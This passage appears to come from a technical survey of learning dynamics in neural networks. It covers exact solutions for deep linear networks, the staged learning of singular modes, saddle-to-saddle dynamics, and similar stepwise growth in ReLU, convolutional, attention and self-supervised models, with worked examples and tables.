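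The result for the linear network is good evidence that the special start is a convenience rather than the cause of the order. The result for the tanh network is weaker evidence about nonlinear networks in general. Tanh units are nearly linear when weights are small, so the formula should work early in training in any case. The task also did not need a nonlinear network, because a linear map can match inputs at right angles to each other to any set of outputs. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the agreement was probably "problem dependent", and that their solutions should not be expected to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

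### Broad categories before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones. Earlier simulations with nonlinear networks had produced the same order but did not show which features of the training data caused it. In their paper on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues used the exact solution to identify those features.

The table of living things shows the argument on a small scale. Its four modes have strengths 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1. With the settings of the worked example, they reach half strength at these times:

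| Mode | Half-learning time |
|---|---|
| What all four items have in common | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | 3.45 |

Saxe and colleagues proved that this order extends beyond their small simulation. In data from similar branching trees, distinctions get weaker with each step down the tree. If the branches divide into many parts at each level, the time needed to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of branches at its level. Other things being equal, if every branch splits into nine, each level takes about three times as long to learn as the one above it.

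The theory also predicts that the network will make temporary mistakes. In the full table the salmon has a 0 for "flies", but the first two modes together give it 0.5, and the canary-salmon mode has to subtract this. The network learns that mode last, so its value for a flying salmon rises to about 0.38 at time 2.6 before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. The total loss never rises during this period, because the network improves on other entries by more than it worsens on this one. A one-layer network starting from zero doesn't make this mistake, because the contributions of the three modes grow in step and always cancel.

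However, the network learns the strongest modes first, not the broadest, and a fine distinction can be stronger than a broad one. Suppose each feature is either +1 or −1. The canary and the salmon differ on 60% of the features, as do the oak and the rose, and each animal agrees with each plant on exactly half. The distinctions within each group are then stronger than the distinction between animals and plants, so the network learns them first. Saxe and colleagues use this possibility to explain why people often learn and use names at an intermediate level, such as "bird", more readily than "animal" or "robin". To predict the order for a given dataset, researchers need to calculate the strengths of the modes rather than rely on a diagram of the categories.

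Strength also affects whether a network can learn a category at all when the data are noisy. Saxe and colleagues considered a group of items that tend to share a group of features, hidden in a larger table of random entries. The network recovers the group only if its coherence exceeds 1, where

coherence = SNR × (items in group × features in group) / √(all items × all features)

and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the features are inside the group than outside. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features with an SNR of 1, a group of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A group of 20 items and 20 features has about 0.32 and disappears in the noise.

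In *Neural networks*, a review that shares an author with the original work, Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) conclude that deep linear networks qualitatively capture much of the development seen in nonlinear models of semantic learning. This qualitative comparison supports the order in which distinctions are learned and the abruptness of the changes, but does not test predicted learning times against children's. Linear networks also cannot learn tasks in which the right response to an item depends on the context.

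### What each assumption contributes

| Assumption | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Linear units | One matrix describes everything the network does, so researchers can compare it with the data mode by mode. |
| Squared error | The training examples matter only through their correlations. |
| Very small steps | A differential equation can replace the separate updates. |
| Whitened inputs | The input-output modes are the only patterns in the equations. |
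| At least as many hidden units as modes | Every mode can reach its full strength. |
| A separate direction for each mode at the start | There is no competition, so each mode has its own equation. |
| Equal starting strength in both layers | One quantity, u, can replace a and b. |
| Small starting weights | Growth is exponential at first, which spreads the modes out in time. |

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the network has only k hidden units and there are more than k modes, it learns only the k strongest. The steps don't have to be vanishingly small, but they must be short compared with the time the strongest mode takes to grow.

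The assumption that the inputs are whitened matters more. The solution still holds if the inputs vary by different amounts along different patterns, as long as these are the same patterns that appear in the input-output modes. Saxe and colleagues found that this was approximately true of MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. When it is not true, the modes no longer separate. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equations then gain an extra matrix, which relates the patterns along which the inputs vary to the patterns in the input-output modes. These equations may still be interpretable, but the formula for u(t) no longer follows from them.

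*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) analyzes one such case, a network with a single output whose inputs varied much more in one direction than in any other. Training had two phases. The weights first grew in the direction of the input-output correlation, then turned sharply towards the correct solution. With whitened inputs, the same task would have only one mode and one sigmoid rise. In one simulation, the dominant direction had 21 times the variance of the others and was only weakly related to the target, and the weights first grew in a direction about 64 degrees away from the correct one. So the pattern a network learns first may be strong mainly because the inputs vary a lot in that direction, and the network may later have to correct it.

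Small random weights come close to satisfying the assumption of separate directions, even though it looks the least realistic of the assumptions. When all weights are tiny, the competition terms are negligible because they multiply three small quantities. Each mode's two lists, a and b, then follow τ da/dt = sb and τ db/dt = sa. Their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks exponentially, so the lists become nearly identical while both are still too small to affect the loss.

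Researchers call this silent alignment. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) proved that it happens in large networks where one layer starts at zero and the other at small random values unrelated to the data. As the starting scale ρ shrinks, the directions of the modes line up with the data within a fixed time, during which the loss does not change. The network learns later, on a timescale proportional to ln(1/ρ). By time k ln(1/ρ), it has learned the modes with strengths above 1/(2k). The formula of Saxe and colleagues gives the same threshold when u₀ is very small, so in this setting the network does not need the special start to learn the modes in this order. Martin and colleagues still assume whitened inputs.

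Equal strength in the two layers is a reasonable approximation for small random weights, since random lists of the same kind have similar lengths. To see why it matters, let c be the constant difference between a² and b². The exact equation for a mode is then

τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u)

If one layer starts much stronger than the other, c is large and the square root barely changes during training. Modes with the same c then learn at the same relative rate, as in a one-layer network. A hidden layer alone is therefore not enough to produce the order, and large starting weights can also weaken it.

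Theories that add the noise of real training still rely on some of these assumptions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), for instance, assumes balanced layers and aligned modes to derive a separate equation for each mode.

Larger networks may be far from meeting these conditions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the singular patterns of neighbouring layers did not match at the start of training. A weak match appeared among the strongest patterns soon afterwards and then faded. Strong patterns might still come first in such networks, but researchers would need something other than this derivation to show it.

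### Which neurons carry a mode

The solution determines when the network learns each mode, but not which hidden units carry it. If A is the diagonal matrix of the modes' current strengths, the two layers are

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ

The columns of V and U are the input and output patterns, and R is any matrix that rotates the hidden layer's activity without changing lengths or angles. The rotation cancels when W₂ multiplies W₁, so every choice of R gives the same outputs and the same loss throughout training.

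The columns below show the activity of two hidden units after training, in two equally good networks. In the first pair of columns, one unit carries the animal-plant mode from the table of living things and the other carries the canary-salmon mode. In the second pair, R rotates this activity by 45 degrees.

| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
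| Salmon | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Oak | −0.66 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Rose | −0.66 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

The original and rotated networks learn the same modes at the same times, but their individual units behave differently. Someone who examined the units one at a time would find an animal detector in the original network, but a salmon detector and a canary detector in the rotated one. In the original network, unit 1 becomes active before unit 2, whereas both units in the rotated network first respond to animals in general and later specialise in different animals.

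The similarities between items do not depend on R. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different small random weights and found that individual units responded differently, but the pattern of similarities across the whole hidden layer was nearly identical. Training a linear network therefore produces the same set of modes each time, while the random starting weights determine how the units share them.

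Nonlinear networks do not generally have this freedom, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately and a rotation would change the output. Their individual units can therefore matter in ways the linear theory does not describe. The theory can explain why a network learns to distinguish animals from plants before it distinguishes canaries from salmon, but explaining why a particular neuron or attention head comes to encode either distinction requires a model of that component.

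## Growth one rank at a time, from saddle to saddle

The formula for u(t) describes each singular mode of a deep linear network separately. Together, the modes trace a path through weight space that passes close to one saddle point after another, which explains why the loss falls in steps. Theorists can also use this path to describe the stages in problems where nobody can solve the training equations.

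### Eight fixed points

In the earlier example, the target strengths are 3, 1 and 0.5. Each mode follows τ du/dt = 2u(s − u), so it stops changing only at u = 0 or u = s. Three modes with two possible resting values each give eight combinations at which the gradient is zero. Each combination corresponds to a family of weight settings, since rotating the hidden layer's activity leaves the outputs unchanged.

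The loss at each combination is half the sum of the squared strengths of the missing modes. With no modes learned, it is ½(3² + 1² + 0.5²) = 5.125.

| Modes learned | Rank | Loss | Does training from small weights pass close to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.125 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 4.625 | No |
| 1 and 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | Yes |
| 3 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
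| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 3, 1 and 0.5 | 3 | 0 | Yes |

Only the last combination is a minimum. The other seven are saddle points, because the loss would fall if both layers strengthened a missing mode together. The loss curve has plateaus near 5.125, 0.625 and 0.125 before it reaches zero. At each plateau, the network has the lowest loss possible for its rank.

With the three strengths as coordinates, the eight combinations are the corners of a box with sides of 3, 1 and 0.5. Training from very small weights runs close to three edges of the box, one after another, and slows down at each corner. A one-layer network trained from zero on the same whitened data crosses the box in a straight line, because all its modes are always at the same fraction of their final strength. It has no saddle points or plateaus.

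The path approaches the corners without reaching them, and it gets closer when the starting strength u₀ is smaller. With u₀ = 0.001, the loss at time 2 is about 0.57 and still falling, so the plateau at 0.625 is hard to see. With u₀ = 0.000001, the loss at time 4 is 0.622 and almost constant.

### Why training skips the other four

In the worked example, the other modes are still tiny when the strongest starts growing rapidly, so the network comes close to the corner where it has learned only the strongest mode. The mode of strength 1 is by then larger than the weakest and growing twice as fast, so the network learns it next.

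To reach the corner "3 and 0.5" instead, the weakest mode would have to overtake the middle one. Even for the two to reach half strength at the same time, the middle mode would have to start about 250 times weaker than the others. If the others started at one millionth, it would have to start 250,000 times weaker. Random starting weights give the modes roughly similar strengths, so this order becomes less likely as the starting weights shrink. A path along that edge exists, but gradient flow stays on it only if the middle mode's strength is exactly zero.

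*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) calculates how much of the weights lies outside the strongest mode when training leaves the saddle point at zero, given random starting weights. If the weights start at scale ε, this remainder has grown only to about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) by then, where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For example, if s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the remainder is about 0.01. The same calculation applies near the next saddle point with the learned mode removed, although the paper's argument for the later saddle points is informal.

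The rank grows by more than one at a time when modes have the same strength. In the table of living things, the canary-salmon and oak-rose modes both have strength 1. From equal starting strengths, they grow together, and the rank goes straight from two to four.

### More than two layers

Now suppose the network has L layers of weights, and each layer gives a mode the same strength a, so that u = aᴸ. Each layer's gradient contains the strengths of the other L − 1 layers as factors:

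τ da/dt = a^(L − 1) (s − u)

Because u = aᴸ, it changes L a^(L − 1) times as fast as a, which gives

τ du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

Setting L = 2 gives the earlier equation, and setting L = 1 gives the one-layer equation τ du/dt = s − u. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) rescaled the loss to remove the factor L, then used the general equation to study how depth affects the stages.

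While u is tiny, s − u is almost equal to s, and integrating gives the approximate time a mode takes to leave zero:

- With two layers, t ≈ (τ/2s) ln(1/u₀).
- With three or more, t ≈ τ u₀^−(1 − 2/L) / ((L − 2)s).

Making u₀ a thousand times smaller adds a fixed amount, about 3.45τ/s, to the delay in a two-layer network, but makes the delay ten times longer in a three-layer one. The table compares the two-layer half-learning times from the worked example with those for three layers, again with τ = 1.

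| Layers | u₀ | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 13.12 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.14 | 9.14 | 17.84 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 33.1 | 99.1 | 197.9 |

The difference comes from the shape of the loss surface at zero. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, point out that with two layers the surface curves downwards in some directions from zero, so the weights grow exponentially. With L > 2 layers, the first L − 1 derivatives of the loss are zero there, so the surface is much flatter and the weights at first grow more slowly than exponentially.

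Extra layers also keep the weaker modes smaller during the wait. By the time the mode of strength 3 takes off in a two-layer network, the mode of strength 1 has grown from u₀ to about u₀^(2/3), a hundredfold increase if u₀ is one millionth. In a three-layer network it has grown only about 3.4 times, however small u₀ was, because nearly all of its growth comes in a late burst.

To make "separate stages" precise, Gissin and colleagues called the learning of two modes incremental if, at some moment, the stronger has passed a chosen high fraction of its final value while the weaker is still below a chosen low fraction. Taking 90% and 10% as the fractions, and a weaker mode of strength 1, the equation gives these upper limits on u₀:

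| Strength of the stronger mode | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00009 |

If one mode is only 10% stronger than the other, a two-layer network would need an extremely small initialization to learn them in separate stages. Gissin and colleagues proved that as the ratio of the strengths approaches one, the required initialization shrinks exponentially with two layers but only polynomially with three or more. Stages should therefore be easier to see in deeper linear networks at practical initializations, though at very small ones the plateaus may be too long to wait out.

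### Greedy low-rank learning

So far the network has been trained on the whole target table. In matrix completion, it is trained on only some entries and has to fill in the rest, so the data no longer fix the modes in advance. Many completed tables may fit the known entries perfectly, and the training path then determines which one the network learns.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described this path as an algorithm, which they call greedy low-rank learning. For simplicity they considered symmetric tables W with no negative eigenvalues, written as W = UUᵀ, so that the number of columns in U limits the rank. If f(W) is the loss, the algorithm goes as follows:

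1. Start with W = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Find the top eigenvector of −∇f(W), which is the single pattern whose addition to W would lower the loss fastest. If its eigenvalue is not positive, stop.
3. Add a very small multiple of this eigenvector to U as a new column, which raises the maximum rank by one.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until they stop changing, then return to step 2.

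When the target is fully visible, step 2 selects the strongest remaining mode each time, so the algorithm passes through the same corners of the box as the network. When it is only partly visible, step 4 matters more, because adding a pattern can change the best values for the earlier ones. Gissin and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recover a 50 × 50 matrix of rank four from few measurements. At the start of each new stage, all the modes the network had already learned changed again.

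The algorithm settles a question about which completion training prefers. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that gradient flow from extremely small weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues constructed a counterexample, a symmetric 4 × 4 table with these known entries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
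| 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | ? | ? | 100 | ? |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | ? | ? |
| 4 | 100 | ? | ? | ? |

The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank two and a norm of 400. Another completion has rank one, but its nuclear norm is 20,002 because a single pattern has to produce some entries as large as 10,000. Both have zero loss, so the loss alone cannot explain why gradient flow converges to the rank-one completion. It does so because training reaches rank-one matrices before rank-two ones and stops when one fits the observed entries.

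### What the theorems cover

The picture of training as a series of visits to saddle points is more complete than the proofs behind it.

| Source | Setting | Proved | Conjectured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gissin and colleagues | Fully visible target, with every layer starting as the same small multiple of the identity matrix | Each mode follows its own equation, which fixes the whole order. | The pattern also holds for random starts and small datasets, where they had only experiments. |
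| Li and colleagues | Two-layer factorization with a smooth convex loss | As the starting weights shrink, the first stage matches the greedy algorithm. Training ends there if a rank-one table minimises the loss. | Later stages match if training approaches each saddle point with some component along the strongest remaining pattern. |
| Jacot and colleagues | Any number of layers, random starting weights and a convex loss | The path from zero leads to a rank-one saddle point, with probability 1 for up to three layers and at least ½ for more. | The path continues through saddle points of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. |

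Jacot and colleagues explained why their proof stopped after the first step. Random initialization ensures that the weights have some component along the best direction out of the first saddle point. But training determines how they reach the next one, and they could in principle arrive along a bad direction. Jacot and colleagues suggested that adding a little random noise near each saddle point would solve this. In networks with more than two layers, the analysis used at zero also doesn't carry over to later saddle points, because the loss surface around them curves upwards in some directions and is flat in others.

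The gap is smaller in the simplest case. For large two-layer networks with whitened inputs and one layer starting at zero, Martin and colleagues' silent alignment theorem already gives the full order of the modes. Jacot and colleagues' unproven conjecture concerns deeper networks and losses such as the matrix completion loss.

Experiments agree with the conjectured path. Li and colleagues trained networks to complete a 20 × 20 table of rank three from 30% of its entries. Gradient descent passed near the same four points as the greedy algorithm, including zero and the final solution, and came closer to them when the starting weights were smaller. Networks with three or more layers came much closer than those with two. Jacot and colleagues found three plateaus when they trained a four-layer network to complete a 10 × 10 table of rank three.

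They also tested whether the path affects the result, using a 30 × 30 table of rank one with 20% of its entries visible. Training from small starting weights brought the error on the hidden entries close to zero. Training from large ones produced solutions with nearly full rank, which did about as badly as predicting zero everywhere, or worse.

### Image embeddings that gain one dimension at a time

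All of these tests used small artificial tables. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) looked for the same steps in networks trained on photographs. In self-supervised learning the images have no labels. The network receives two random crops of each image and turns each crop into a list of d numbers, called an embedding. One training method, Barlow Twins, rewards the network when the embeddings of the two crops agree, and penalises it when different numbers in the list carry the same information.

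The researchers first solved a linear version, in which a single matrix W produces the embeddings. They simplified the loss to the squared difference between the identity matrix and

C = WΓWᵀ

where Γ records how the pixels of one crop vary with those of the other. Since W appears twice in this expression, its gradient contains W as a factor, and growth from small weights is exponential even though the model has only one layer. The steps come from the form of the loss, whereas in a deep linear network they come from depth.

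Each eigenvalue λ of C rises from near zero to one, in a nearly sigmoid curve, at about time

t ≈ ln(1/λ₀) / (8γ)

where λ₀ is its starting value and γ is the corresponding eigenvalue of Γ. The loss is the sum of (1 − λ)² over the d dimensions, so it starts near d and falls by one at each step. Every step has the same height, whether the pattern behind it is strong or weak. In a deep linear network, by contrast, stronger modes produce larger drops, so the size of a drop is a guide to a pattern's strength only for some losses.

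This model has many solutions with zero loss, because any d patterns with positive γ give one. When its weights start small, it learns the d strongest patterns. The order of learning therefore determines which patterns the finished model represents.

Simon and colleagues tested the linear solution on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each crop had 1,200 pixel values and each embedding 10 dimensions, and the weights started at a scale of 10⁻⁷. The measured losses and eigenvalues agreed closely with the formulas.

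They then trained ResNet-50, a widely used deep convolutional network, on the larger image set STL-10 with Barlow Twins and two other methods, SimCLR and VICReg. They set the starting weights to about a tenth of their usual size. All three runs showed clear steps, each adding one large eigenvalue, though accuracy fell by a few percent. The network's hidden layers gained dimensions at the same moments as the embeddings, which the theory did not predict.

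With ordinary starting weights, the steps were less clean. The eigenvalues still fell into two groups, those that had grown and those that had not, and moved from the second group to the first during training. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, however, several may have moved at once. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

The theory was less successful at predicting which patterns the networks would learn. Applying it to a nonlinear network requires a table of how strongly a training step on one image changes the output for another. Predictions based on the table at the start of training fitted poorly. With the table measured after training, the predicted and actual embeddings overlapped by 0.52 to 0.62, compared with 0.025 for random embeddings. That is far above chance, but the researchers had to train the network before they could make the prediction. The experiments are therefore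 good evidence that embeddings gain dimensions in stages, but weaker evidence that the linear model identifies what each stage adds.

### Word vectors

Word2vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, is closer to the linear theory. It learns from which words occur near each other in text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg that links word2vec to factorizing a table of pointwise mutual information. Each entry in that table is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Training word2vec is therefore similar to the factorization problems above, but with a table computed from real text.

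Karkada and colleagues (2025) used this similarity in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They solved the training equations for close relatives of word2vec and found that the word vectors gain one independent direction at a time.

The order also depends on how the loss weights different errors. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* compares two versions of a simplified model that predicts the next token. With ordinary squared error, the model learns the modes one by one, but with a suitably weighted squared error, it learns them all at once.

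## The same staged growth in ReLU, convolutional and attention networks

In the linear and nearly linear networks described so far, each stage is an increase in rank. Most networks in use are nonlinear, and rank is not an obvious measure of what they have learned. Zhang and colleagues proposed a more general measure, the number of units a network effectively uses, and explained why training often raises this number in steps.

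Their theory covers any layer whose output is a sum of contributions from interchangeable units:

output = φ(x; u₁)v₁ + φ(x; u₂)v₂ + … + φ(x; u_H)v_H

Here uᵢ stands for the weights into unit i, vᵢ for the weights out of it, and φ for the operation that every unit performs. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors, called kernels, at every position in an image, and each kernel is a unit. In an attention layer, a unit is a head, with the key and query weights as u and the value weights as v.

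### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero. It does as well as one unit can, but its loss is still above zero. We can build a two-unit network with the same output by giving both units the original incoming weights u and splitting the outgoing weight v into 0.3v and 0.7v. The gradient for each outgoing weight depends only on the unit's activity and the remaining errors, which are the same as before, so it is still zero. The gradient for each unit's incoming weights is 0.3 or 0.7 times its old value, so it is also zero. The two-unit network therefore has zero gradient, although the second unit could lower the loss.

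Zhang and colleagues proved that every point with zero gradient in a narrow network reappears in this way, as an "embedded fixed point", in any wider network with the same architecture. The best solution of a network too narrow for its task becomes a saddle point of the wider network, always in deep linear networks and under mild conditions in other architectures. The loss surface of a wide network therefore contains saddle points for the best solution with one unit, the best with two, and so on.

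There are four ways to add the extra unit, and the choice of φ determines which of them work:

- Copy a unit and split its outgoing weight. This works for any φ.
- Add a unit with zero weights. This works if a unit with zero incoming weights has no output.
- Add a unit whose weights are multiples of another unit's. This works if multiplying the incoming weights multiplies the output by the same factor. ReLU units, which output u·x when it is positive and zero otherwise, meet this condition for positive factors.
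- Add a unit whose weights combine those of several others. This works if φ is linear in the incoming weights.

Fukumizu and Amari found the first two constructions in 2000. The other two mattered for training, because networks in the new experiments approached saddle points involving zero, proportional or combined weights, but not split copies.

### How a wide network acts like a narrow one

The paths between these saddle points run along invariant manifolds. Two units with identical weights have identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical for the rest of training and together can compute only what one unit could.

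Units with proportional weights can act as a single unit. Suppose one ReLU unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, and another has 2u and 2v. The second unit's activity is 2·ReLU(u·x), so it contributes 4v·ReLU(u·x), and the two together contribute 5v·ReLU(u·x). A single unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight 5v would contribute the same amount. The second unit's gradients are also twice as large as the first's, so its weights stay twice as large throughout training.

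The effective width of a layer is the smallest number of units that could express what it now computes. For example, a layer of 50 ReLU neurons whose weights are all positive multiples of one another has an effective width of one. In a typical stage of training, the weights start near a saddle point with some effective width, move away from it along a path close to a manifold whose effective width is one higher, and approach another saddle point on that manifold.

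Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of two-layer network on tasks that required two units. All six reached a plateau with one effective unit before they learned the full solution.

| Network | A simpler solution has | Weights on the middle plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | lower rank | all neurons share one pattern |
| Linear, convolutional | fewer kernels | all kernels share one pattern |
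| ReLU, fully connected | fewer kinks | neurons are positive multiples of one another |
| ReLU, convolutional | fewer kernels | kernels are positive multiples of one another |
| Linear attention | fewer heads | one head is large, the rest are near zero |
| Quadratic | fewer neurons | one neuron is large, the rest are near zero |

A "kink" is the point where a ReLU unit's output changes from zero to a rising line. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns comparisons between queries and keys into weights that add up to one. Quadratic neurons output (u·x)².

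The differences in the last column affect what ablation can reveal. In the linear and ReLU networks, many neurons share what a stage adds, so removing one of them should make little difference. In linear attention, each stage adds one head, and removing that head should undo the stage. Zhang and colleagues call these distributed and localized features, respectively, and note that networks with localized features are easier to prune.

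### Directions that separate, and units that separate

The stages are distinct only if something holds back the other units while one grows. Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that do this.

One mechanism operates when φ is linear in the incoming weights. As in the deep linear networks of the previous sections, weights near a saddle point grow exponentially, and fastest along the strongest mode that the network has not yet learned. This is true for every unit, so all the units turn towards the same mode. The differences in growth rate come from the data.

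The other operates when φ is quadratic in the incoming weights, as in linear attention. A head's contribution is a product of its key, query and value weights, so it grows like a mode in a three-layer linear network, very slowly at first and then in a late burst. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t)

Suppose one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009.

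| Time | 0 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head starting at 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Head starting at 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.083 |

A 10% difference at the start becomes a twelvefold difference. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the smaller head would have stayed at 90% of the larger, and both would have become large at about the same time. The gap widens further when the starting values are smaller. If the heads start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, the smaller one is only about 0.009 when the larger reaches 1.

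Under the equation, the larger head would reach infinity at time 100. In a real network, the error shrinks as the head grows, which stops the growth. The other heads are still small, so one of them can then outgrow the rest in the same way. Zhang and colleagues derived the separation from fuller equations for quadratic layers with a single output, assuming some conditions on the data and random starting weights.

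The data still influence the timing, because a unit grows faster when the pattern it picks up is stronger. But the starting weights determine which unit grows first. When one attention head in such a model learns before the others, the best explanation may be that it started with larger weights.

### Tests of the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested on simulated linear networks and linear attention models. The data contained three patterns with strengths in the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓.

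Adding neurons to a linear network should barely change its plateaus if it already has enough neurons to learn every mode. Adding heads to a linear attention model should shorten its plateaus, because the largest of many random starting values tend to be closer together than the largest of a few. In the equation above, a second head that started at 0.0099 would take off about 1 unit of time after the first, and one that started at 0.009 would take off about 11 units after the first. The simulations confirmed both predictions.

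In the next test, the three patterns were equally strong. The linear network learned them all at once after a single initial plateau, while linear attention still went through several, although they were shorter. This test is the most informative because earlier work had attributed the plateaus in linear attention to differences in strength, which could not explain why they remained when the strengths were equal.

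Another test separated the effect of starting near an invariant manifold from that of starting near a saddle point. A linear network started with large weights of low rank plus a small random perturbation, which put it close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle point. The loss fell immediately, without the usual first plateau, and then alternated between plateaus and drops. Training can therefore proceed in stages even when the starting weights are not small, if they are near a manifold with too few effective units for the task.

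The researchers also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks, each with 1,000 hidden neurons, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each sharp drop in the loss came as one more singular value grew in the first layer. The middle plateau was longer when the digits were harder to tell apart. In the linear network, the strength that governed the plateau's length was 3.90 for 0 and 1, and 1.38 for the harder pair, 3 and 5. The images were real, but the starting weights were about one millionth, far smaller than usual.

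### Limits of the analysis

Tanh networks are an exception. With small starting weights, a tanh network begins like a linear one, so its neurons all turn towards the same pattern. But doubling the weights into a tanh neuron does not double its output, since tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(2) is 0.96. Neurons with proportional weights therefore do not stay proportional, and the network need not keep acting like a single neuron. Zhang and colleagues could not predict what happened after the first drop in the loss, and they doubt that tanh networks generally learn by moving from saddle to saddle.

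The quadratic analysis also doesn't cover ordinary softmax attention. When a head's key and query weights are zero, it attends equally to every position and still outputs the average of the values, so the first term in φ is constant rather than quadratic.

The embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds exist in networks of any depth, but the analysis of growth covers only two layers. In simulations, several deeper networks also learned in stages, including a model that combined linear attention with two fully connected linear layers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the type of separation in a layer depends on how many factors in the product of weights belong to each unit alone. A three-layer linear network multiplies three sets of weights, as linear attention does, but all the units in its second hidden layer share the first set. Those units should therefore separate by direction,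 as in a two-layer linear network, and they did so in simulations.

In a deep network it is also unclear which layer gains a unit at each stage. Skip connections, which carry activity past one or more layers, complicate this further, because a network that has them might become more complex by starting to use another layer rather than another unit. Four-layer networks with skip connections learned faster than those without, because the weights in the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew.

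The proofs cover the saddle points, the manifolds and simplified equations for growth near the starting point. As in the linear case, the argument that training goes on to reach the next saddle point is informal. Zhang and colleagues leave open how close the weights have to be for this step and whether the current saddle point is enough to determine the next one. They also do not know whether their list of fixed points is complete. If it is, a network on a plateau near a saddle point is always computing something a smaller network could compute.

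### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves a result about deep ReLU networks, but only for the first stage. It treats all the weights as a single vector with a direction and a length. Near zero, the direction changes much faster than the length, so it settles first. The vector then grows along this direction, called the escape direction, until the network leaves the saddle point.

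They studied the fastest escape direction and found that its deeper layers are close to rank one. Their upper limit on the ratio of the second singular value to the first in layer ℓ shrinks in proportion to ℓ^(−1/4), so a layer has to be 16 times deeper for the limit to halve. A six-layer network trained on MNIST showed the pattern more clearly than the theorem guarantees. After it left the first saddle point, every layer had one dominant singular value, most distinctly in layers 4 to 6, and a second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

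Early layers can have a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues gave an example with eight evenly spaced points on a circle, whose targets alternate between +1 and −1, and a network with three weight layers. If every layer has rank one, the highest escape speed is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The network can escape faster, at a speed of 0.5, by using four neurons in the first hidden layer that respond to the right, left, top and bottom of the circle and all feed one neuron in the second. In experiments, wider networks were more likely to find an escape faster than 0.414.

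None of the four neurons is a positive multiple of another, so the first layer gains four effective units in one stage. Counting the units in each layer may therefore not be the right way to measure the size of a step in deep ReLU networks. Bantzis and colleagues suggest using the bottleneck rank instead, which is the smallest number of values through which one part of a network could pass everything the next part needs. The rank is one in this example, because everything passes through the single neuron in the second hidden layer. They conjecture that the bottleneck rank rises gradually from one saddle point to the next.

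### Rank increase in transformers

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, had already proved that a simplified transformer with softmax attention learns in stages. They assumed that each head's weight matrices were diagonal (zero everywhere off the diagonal). The network then depends on its attention weights only through products of two numbers, either a key weight times a query weight or a value weight times an output weight. The output weights carry the head's result back to the shared list.

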